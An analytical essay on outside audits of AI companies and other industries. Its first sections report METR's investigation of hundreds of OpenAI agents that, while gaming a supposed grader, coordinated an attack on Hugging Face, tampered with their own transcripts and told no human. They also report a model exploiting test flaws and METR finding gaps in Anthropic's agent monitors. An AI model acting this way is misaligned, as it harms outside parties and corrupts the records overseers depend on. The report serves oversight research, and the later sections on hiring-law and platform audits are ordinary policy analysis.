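In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves, a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and break into a practice program through one specified weakness, but hundreds of agents found one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

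OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed in advance: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the exercises themselves contributed. The researchers didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or whether its planned fixes would work.

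OpenAI also set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and the part of their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that happened after 13 July.

The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't query the main model, an internal prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The researchers therefore couldn't run replays like those the UK AI Security Institute ran on Mythos 5.

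### Why the agents attacked

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The public had previously heard of only one or two attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had already disclosed the message board in a conference talk on 5 August. METR's main contribution was a detailed account of how the agents organised themselves and why they attacked.

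To pass an exercise, an agent had to submit a secret code, called a flag, from the program it was attacking. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything.

The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that a scoring system would check their transcripts and fail them if they hadn't used the intended weakness. Although OpenAI wasn't running any such check, the agents spent days trying to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the supposed check worked.

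METR had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to those labels, 97 joined to get information about the scoring or access to it, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 to help other agents. (An agent could have several reasons.) The researchers didn't have time to check the labels closely, so the motives are less certain than the number of attackers. Still, the main conclusion makes sense, because agents that could already calculate their flags had little need for stolen answers.

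The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents on the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. One agent decided not to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, saying this would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

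### How more data changed the findings

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It first gave the researchers about 80 transcripts that it had selected, and later added about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, METR picked messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, it could trace only three to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

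OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and found a likely author for six more. It couldn't match the remaining message, and with a sample of only 100, the share of messages missing from the transcripts could still be as high as about 5%. Some transcripts also had gaps, so METR estimates that it saw a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

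The researchers learned only on this last visit that agents had successfully tampered with their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of at least one command. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, although more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect. METR would have missed the tampering if the investigation had ended after two days as planned.

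OpenAI may not have meant to hide anything. It had built the first set by searching for signs of the break-in, which is a reasonable way to find the worst behaviour but is likely to miss other relevant material. An auditor who accepts a company's selection should at least run a completeness test like METR's, which requires only a list of events that no one else has filtered.

Another problem was that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The same model powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. It made mistakes that METR thinks a reasonable human researcher mostly wouldn't have made, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging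 Face under a harmless-sounding label, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but couldn't rule it out.

### Was it an independent report?

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text.

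A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the same people next time. METR partly concedes this. It wrote that it knew its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its editing and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

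The report still contains a good deal that embarrasses OpenAI, so the company's control over it had limits. The choice of questions probably protected OpenAI more than the redactions did. The report covers in detail why an agent joined the attack, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped it.

OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. In it, OpenAI credits the METR and Redwood assessment with informing its analysis and says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. The report also sets out steps to prevent a similar incident, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). METR didn't see this account before publication or assess those steps, so it's hard to tell whether METR's work led to any of them.

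### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

In its second review, METR examined how much AI is accelerating AI research at Anthropic. If models help to build their successors, dangerous abilities may emerge sooner, leaving less time to prepare safeguards. But outsiders see only the models a company releases, and can't easily tell whether better AI, more staff or more computing power produced them.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how quickly Anthropic is improving its models, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and AI use. It didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up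 the Teams Building AI* (2026).

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. One possible explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

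METR also guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing didn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

All of this applies to *well-specified* tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that someone can check. A company could double its progress on these tasks but improve much more slowly at messier work.

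METR's conclusion probably didn't surprise Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recalls that the company's chief executive had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. METR gave the public an outside estimate of something the company already believed. METR's estimate of AI's share matters more, because outsiders had been relying on Anthropic's word. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that its most direct evidence for this was also what it could "least" substantiate in public.

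Outsiders still can't check much of this because Anthropic heavily redacted the evidence. Readers can dispute the benchmark analysis, but they have to put a lot of trust in METR's reading of the rest, since METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The third review also came out on 5 November and drew on the same access. It examined the section of Anthropic's August risk report about the danger that AI might automate AI research.

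The public version of the report said that AI made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company still considered a factor above 2 plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

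The public statement was arguably true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to detect a 1.5% difference. METR's interval for the related benchmark measure ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A reader of the public version could easily have imagined a speed-up of 1.5 and concluded that the company was well below 2.

That mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

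Without the private version, METR couldn't have found the gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote internally. An auditor checking only whether Anthropic had published a report on time would have found nothing wrong. It also isn't clear that the wording would break Illinois's ban on misleading statements.

Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

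METR's review may have contributed to Anthropic's statement, but the timing doesn't prove it. METR argued that models from July might already have crossed the line, and Anthropic gave a different reason. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose important risks, and Anthropic may have been preparing the statement before METR published.

METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning on the subject before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a similar section of the company's February report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used AI. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys.

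### Have reviews changed what companies do?

The best evidence concerns repairs to particular safeguards. METR attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Government institutes in the UK and the US have also found problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. These cases are fairly convincing because the reviewer reported a specific fault and the company fixed it.

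Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which had a bigger effect, but Anthropic took the model offline because of a government order. A critical report alone might have led to the new classifier but not the suspension.

METR's three reviews had little chance of stopping a release. OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the break-in, and the two Anthropic reviews covered progress that had already happened. An earlier review is more likely to affect a release, but early tests can be inconclusive. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to estimate the length of tasks the model could complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The model often exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer.

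eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes what happened next. If METR counted those attempts as failures, the answer was 11.3 hours. If it left them out, the answer was 71 hours, and if it counted them as successes, more than 270. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. A company that wanted to release the model could hardly have asked for a less inconvenient result, even though METR had learned something worrying about how the model behaved.

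Other reviews mostly confirm what a company has written. In March, METR (2026) examined an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and thought it generally presented its evidence clearly. A finding like this gives outsiders a better reason to trust the report but leaves the company with little to change.

### The reviews nobody sees

Published reviews may not represent the industry as a whole, because nearly all of them require the company's consent. Companies that expect to do well may be more willing to let reviewers in, which would make the industry look safer than it is. Others may agree only after something has gone wrong in public, as OpenAI did after the break-in, and this would make the industry look more dangerous than it is. Because these biases work in opposite directions, there's no simple way to correct for both.

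Companies also influence how much of a review becomes public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the danger of AI agents misbehaving inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies had no editorial control over the public report, but they decided which non-public evidence it could include, according to METR's posts in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

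The public record probably leaves out some successes, because reviewers may get faults fixed privately without anyone outside hearing about them. It also leaves out companies that refused to let a reviewer in and reviews that collapsed because the two sides couldn't agree on terms. So nobody can tell from the published cases how often an outside review finds a serious problem. Estimating that would require a list of every review that began, including those that never produced a report.

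## Did audits work where the law already required them?

A law that makes audits compulsory and public should stop companies from choosing which results outsiders get to see. Two such laws have been in force long enough to test this. New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the first audits of large online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act came out at the end of 2024. Neither law addresses catastrophic risk, but both rely on an auditor hired by the company to check a complicated algorithm.

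### What New York's auditors calculate

An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates in New York City must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

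The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, and divides it by the share for the group it selects most often. The result is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the tool passes 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule." Local Law 144 doesn't set this or any other limit, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant might still use the figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

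The ratio doesn't reflect the size of the gap in selection rates or the number of applicants. Rates of 3% and 5% give the same ratio, 0.6, as rates of 30% and 50%, though the gap is 2 percentage points instead of 20. Selecting 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men also gives 0.6, but that difference could easily be chance. A tool that selected 40% of both groups on average would produce a gap of at least two people about half the time. A good ratio also doesn't show that the tool picks suitable people, since an employer that chose among many applicants by coin toss would score close to 1. And the audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could still score well.

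Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women do. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 0.92, which is close to parity. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25, but the audit wouldn't report it.

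### 391 employers, 18 audits

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched 391 employers' websites and job listings for the audits, each spending up to 30 minutes per employer, as a keen applicant might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and only 11 had posted both. The 267 employers with New York vacancies at the time accounted for 14 of the audits.

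Anywhere from none to nearly all of the other 373 employers may have broken the law. An employer without an audit may not use such a tool. It may use one but give the score no more weight than an interview, in which case the law doesn't require an audit, even if a competitor with identical software needs one. Or it may have paid for an audit and hidden it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance," in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

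The law's scope was narrow partly because software vendors and employers sought a narrow definition and got it. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors, and on public comments on the draft rules. Civil society groups had warned that employers would use the wording about tools that "substantially assist" a decision to excuse themselves from the law.

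Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down its report, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two areas.

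Compulsory publication didn't end the selection problem. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8, yet auditors said in the interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule.

### How good were the audits?

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the students' finding that only nine of 386 ratios were that low, because one report contains many ratios. The students' 13 distinct reports had about 30 each. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of being low, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio.

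The bigger worry is that the ratios may be wrong. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Several audits left out far more people than they counted. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *x* applicants are unaccounted for, and all of them might belong to the group in question, its true selection rate lies somewhere between these limits:

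selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose the tool passes 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate is 45 / 150, or 30%, and the ratio drops to 0.6. If all 50 were women it passed, their rate is 95 / 150, or about 63%, and the ratio rises to about 1.3. The published 0.9 is therefore consistent with either serious discrimination against women or a clear advantage for them.

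Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28%. The second assumption is more plausible, but nobody has checked it, and people who expect discrimination may be less willing to fill in the form.

When an employer has too little data, the law lets the auditor use "test data". About 16% of the reports did so. In one case the auditor filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results gave no information about the hiring tool. Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same software, and readers often can't tell how much of the pooled data came from the employer named in the report.

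Auditors had trouble getting real data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually holds the model and the records, and has no obligation to the auditor. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. Choosing the sample was another problem. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that auditors are allowed to leave out particular periods as long as they disclose it. An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". A client with no record of applicants' sex assumed that half were women.

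The interviewees didn't agree on what an auditor is. Some advised clients on how to fix problems and then audited them, while others thought any advice ruined their independence. A few employers had another department do the audit and called that independent. Most of the auditors liked the aim of the law, and some said it had got clients to document their AI systems for the first time. One compared the law to the first pancake, which comes out badly but has to come before the others. Because the interviewees were few and sell audits or related services, their praise for the law's side effects deserves some caution and is less convincing than their complaints about their own trade.

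### One problem or seventeen?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who checks the work of public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had examined audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

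The 17 are only potential violations because nobody has investigated them fully. But the department hadn't used its own formal workbook for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help. It also took the 32 companies from researchers' lists of published audits. These companies were among the few employers that had made some effort to comply, so the review couldn't have caught anyone who had ignored the law.

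For those employers, the department waited for complaints, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to test how it handled complaints, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline might not have helped much, since applicants who get a rejection email can't tell whether software or a person rejected them.

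Sources disagree about whether the department could investigate without a complaint. *Null Compliance* describes a law that gives it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement and the department rarely tried it. The Comptroller's reading seems more likely, because checking 32 companies without a complaint is already a proactive review. The department blamed a lack of resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to commit to investigating all 17 potential violations.

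Since then the department has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, says the department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that it favors large penalties. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The city council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. But *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the same basic duties as before, so the department still has to show that a tool is covered before it can demand an audit.

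Connecticut drew on New York's law but dropped its central feature, the mandatory audit. From October 2027, employers there must tell people about automated hiring tools. Courts may consider anti-bias testing when someone sues for discrimination, which at least gives employers a reason to test properly.

### Europe's platform audits

The Digital Services Act makes it much clearer who needs an audit, because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines by name. All 19 services in the first round published an audit.

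The Act's most ambitious duties require platforms to identify, assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as threats to fundamental rights, public health or civic debate. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) examines the conclusions of all 19 audits on these duties. Most opinions were "positive" or "positive with comments". Auditors gave no opinion on four services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok), and only X, formerly Twitter, received a negative opinion.

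Albert finds that auditors mostly checked procedures: whether the platform had documented a risk assessment and linked each risk to some countermeasure. For example, a platform must assess the risks before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. Three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but none concluded that a particular feature should have been assessed, because that would have meant deciding what counts as critical. Compliance audits usually have this weakness, and the law makes it worse by giving auditors no benchmark and letting platforms set their own.

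The four missing opinions followed advice from an industry group that most of the auditors belong to. The group thinks auditors should often give no conclusion on a duty if the Commission is already investigating the platform over it. The Commission may have evidence that the auditor hasn't seen, and an auditor who contradicted the Commission could face legal trouble. That's a reasonable worry for an audit firm, but the advice means that audits often reach no conclusion on the duties where regulators already suspect a problem, and investigations can last for years.

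### Could auditors test what the feeds do?

An outside check would probably be most useful for a platform's recommender systems, which select what each user sees next. The Act requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations and, if they offer more than one option, to let users choose between them.

Suppose a video platform states that viewing time matters most in ranking videos. An auditor can confirm that the statement exists and that an ordinary person could understand it. To check whether it is true, the auditor would need access to the ranking system and engineers who can run it without viewing time, then without each of the other factors in turn, and compare how much the feeds change. That test would verify only the platform's description, not whether the feed harms teenagers, which is harder to determine.

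The published reports make it hard to tell how thoroughly any auditor investigated. Albert writes that the reports are vague about methods and evidence. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that auditors had different expectations for the same requirement and used different terms, so comparing their findings on recommender systems is like comparing "apples to artichokes". The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors' reluctance to assess systemic risks meaningfully, above all those from recommender systems. Even for the simpler transparency duties, Zornetta's (2026) study of the 19 audits found significant problems in verifying what platforms disclose.

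### What X did with a bad report

X's auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry group's advice and gave its opinion even though the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023. FTI found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data risks but couldn't produce it. FTI also objected to a policy under which X leaves up more borderline posts but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy as reducing risk without considering that leaving the posts up might add to it.

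A platform has to publish a response to its audit. X used its response to refuse FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. For the next audit it hired BDO, a member of the industry group, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. Changing auditors is legal and can be healthy, and nobody has shown that X did it to avoid criticism. But X replaced the one auditor that had reported a failure to manage systemic risks, and BDO gave no opinion on that subject.

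The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. Albert notes that the Commission bases its enforcement decisions on its own legal findings, so the fine isn't evidence that the audit worked. At that time the Commission hadn't decided the systemic-risk case or ruled on whether auditors may withhold opinions. It has made some use of the audit reports in an EU overview of systemic risks, which also drew on platforms' own assessments, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. The reports therefore have some value as background for the regulator, but this falls far short of an early warning that leads to a penalty.

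### Would stricter enforcement have been enough?

In New York, a competent review of the 32 companies could have forced them to correct bad audits, but that was the smaller part of the problem. It would have done nothing about employers that had quietly decided the law didn't cover them, unless officials went in and watched how managers used the scores. The law's scope was a bigger problem than the helpline. Europe avoided this problem by naming the companies its law covers, and the American frontier laws, which use computing and revenue thresholds, should mostly avoid it too.

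The poor methods in New York's audits would be fairly easy to fix. The city could ban invented data, require a minimum share of the data to come from the employer's own applicants, and make vendors hand over their records. Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to submit every audit to a public register in a standard format, so that researchers needn't spend hundreds of hours looking for them. These fixes are all possible because the law requires auditors to answer a narrow question with a number.

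Europe's problem with audit methods is harder to solve, because an auditor can't work out from better data how much a platform must do about risks to civic debate. An auditor assessing whether a frontier developer is doing enough would face the same difficulty.

Even if New York enforced its audit law perfectly, employers wouldn't have to fix or drop a biased tool, and researchers still can't say whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring.

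## Could private auditors take the place of a regulator?

In New York and Europe, private auditors checked companies against rules that a government had written. Some people want governments to delegate more. Government would decide what AI companies must achieve, and private bodies would set the detailed requirements, test whether companies meet them and penalise those that don't.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) presents the best-developed version of this idea. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate. They first published the idea in 2019 and have since revised it for a law journal.

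They argue that governments can't write technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI. Industry standards bodies have the engineers, but nobody elected them, and many of the choices involve values as well as engineering. This hardly mattered when a private institute drew up safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. People agree less about when a hiring model is fair.

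### How a regulatory market would work

In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the field must hire one, but can choose which and switch later. The private regulator can impose requirements on the company and fine it.

Suppose a government wants to stop AI models from helping terrorists make biological weapons. It would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a red-teaming company licensed by an expert panel. At first the panel might apply only a general principle, such as requiring methods that give "high confidence" that a model can't help anyone make dangerous toxins. The panel would add more exact measures as it learned which methods work.

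Hadfield and Clark expect such a market to draw money and talent into safety testing. They cite a 2024 estimate that only 2% of AI research concerns safety. An engineer with a better way to test models could start a company to sell it, instead of waiting for an agency to rewrite its rules. Private regulators could also work across borders. Several might test facial recognition by different methods, each country would license the ones it trusted, and a developer could enter several countries by hiring one regulator they had all licensed.

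### What the market needs

This depends on private regulators competing on price and efficiency but never on leniency. Hadfield and Clark think licensing can ensure that, because a regulator that misses the government's target would lose its licence. But the government has to be able to tell when a regulator has missed its target. With self-driving cars, it can count accidents and compare the totals across regulators, but catastrophes are too rare for that kind of comparison.

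Suppose each developer under a careful regulator has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each developer under a lax regulator has a 1% chance. If the lax regulator oversees five developers for three years, there is about an 86% chance (0.99^15) that nothing happens. Its record would then look as good as its careful rival's, and it would probably be cheaper for developers. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, which requires the experts it was already short of. Hadfield and Clark accept that the scheme would reduce this problem but not remove it.

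The market also needs enough customers. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three companies can't support several competing regulators. They hope a government could oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the government might have as many regulators to oversee as companies. The idea seems better suited to software used in hiring than to frontier models.

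The way a government pays private regulators could also weaken their oversight. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model in which regulators and AI companies adapt to each other. In this model, if the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe companies, the companies learn to behave just well enough for the scrutiny they face, and the regulators have little reason to improve. The paper recommends rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have caught, which still requires someone to find out what they missed.

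### Three failures and a modest success

Other industries have delegated safety decisions to private bodies. Hadfield and Clark cite credit ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings about weak government oversight. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen says the limits of third-party assessment have shown up repeatedly, "from the financial industry to aviation".

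**Credit ratings.** Before 2008, American regulators used private agencies' ratings to decide how much capital financial firms needed and what some funds could buy. The banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them. Hadfield and Clark point out that the agencies were shielded from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight.

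Competition may have made credit ratings less reliable. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied corporate bonds as a third agency, Fitch, took business from the two leaders. The leaders' ratings rose and became less useful for predicting which companies would default. In 2010 Congress required yearly inspections of the agencies and told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, but bond issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

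The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf. It delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing. The plane had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. According to Hadfield and Clark, government inspectors had warned before the crashes that the FAA's oversight was inadequate. A 2020 law kept delegation but requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work, and it penalises managers who pressure them.

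The Boeing case is better evidence about self-certification than about outside audits, since an AI auditor would at least work for a different company from the one it audits. The breast implant scandal is a closer comparison for AI audits.

In the European Union, medical devices such as breast implants need approval from a notified body, the kind of private certifier that also checks some AI systems. The German firm TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that was secretly filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected its business records or had the implants examined. France's public regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures.

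The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that the old rules hadn't generally required certifiers to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs of trouble. TÜV Rheinland could therefore follow its usual procedure and miss the fraud. EU law now requires certifiers to carry out an unannounced audit and test samples at least every five years, and governments supervise certifiers more strictly.

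**Product safety laboratories.** The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, requires many kinds of electrical equipment to have approval from a private laboratory it recognises. The best known, UL, began in 1894 with backing from insurers. Manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory here too, but there has been no scandal as large as those in the other three systems.

Several things probably help. The laboratories test against published standards, so a manufacturer can't shop around for an easier standard. They make surprise visits to factories, and OSHA inspects the laboratories. Faulty equipment causes fires that people notice and insurers pay for. Private experts can also work quickly. When hoverboards began catching fire in late 2015, UL had a safety standard ready within months, and the federal consumer safety agency then warned sellers that boards that didn't meet it could be recalled.

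Frontier AI is harder to test than hoverboards, and in that respect it is more like mortgage securities. An engineer can overheat a hundred hoverboard batteries and see which ones burn, but nobody has an equally direct test of whether a model will help cause a disaster. Where direct tests exist, private laboratories can do most of the testing, but they still need a public agency that can check their work and take dangerous products off the market.

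### California's vanishing safe harbour

The original version of California's SB 813 offered developers a generous safe harbour. A developer whose model had a certificate would have an *affirmative defence* if the model injured someone or damaged property, so the person suing would lose unless the developer's misconduct was intentional.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives the example of a company that puts self-driving cars on the road despite noticing serious safety problems in them. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian and its AI was certified, the family couldn't successfully sue either the company or the AI's developer for negligence. The certifier might lose its designation, but that wouldn't compensate the family.

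The bill also gave the attorney general little control over certifiers. The office had to designate at least one, couldn't modify a certifier's plan, and would rely on each certifier's own yearly audit of its independence.

Legislators weakened the safe harbour in stages:

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
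| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took due care, until someone offers evidence against it |
| Law signed in September 2026 | The audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case |

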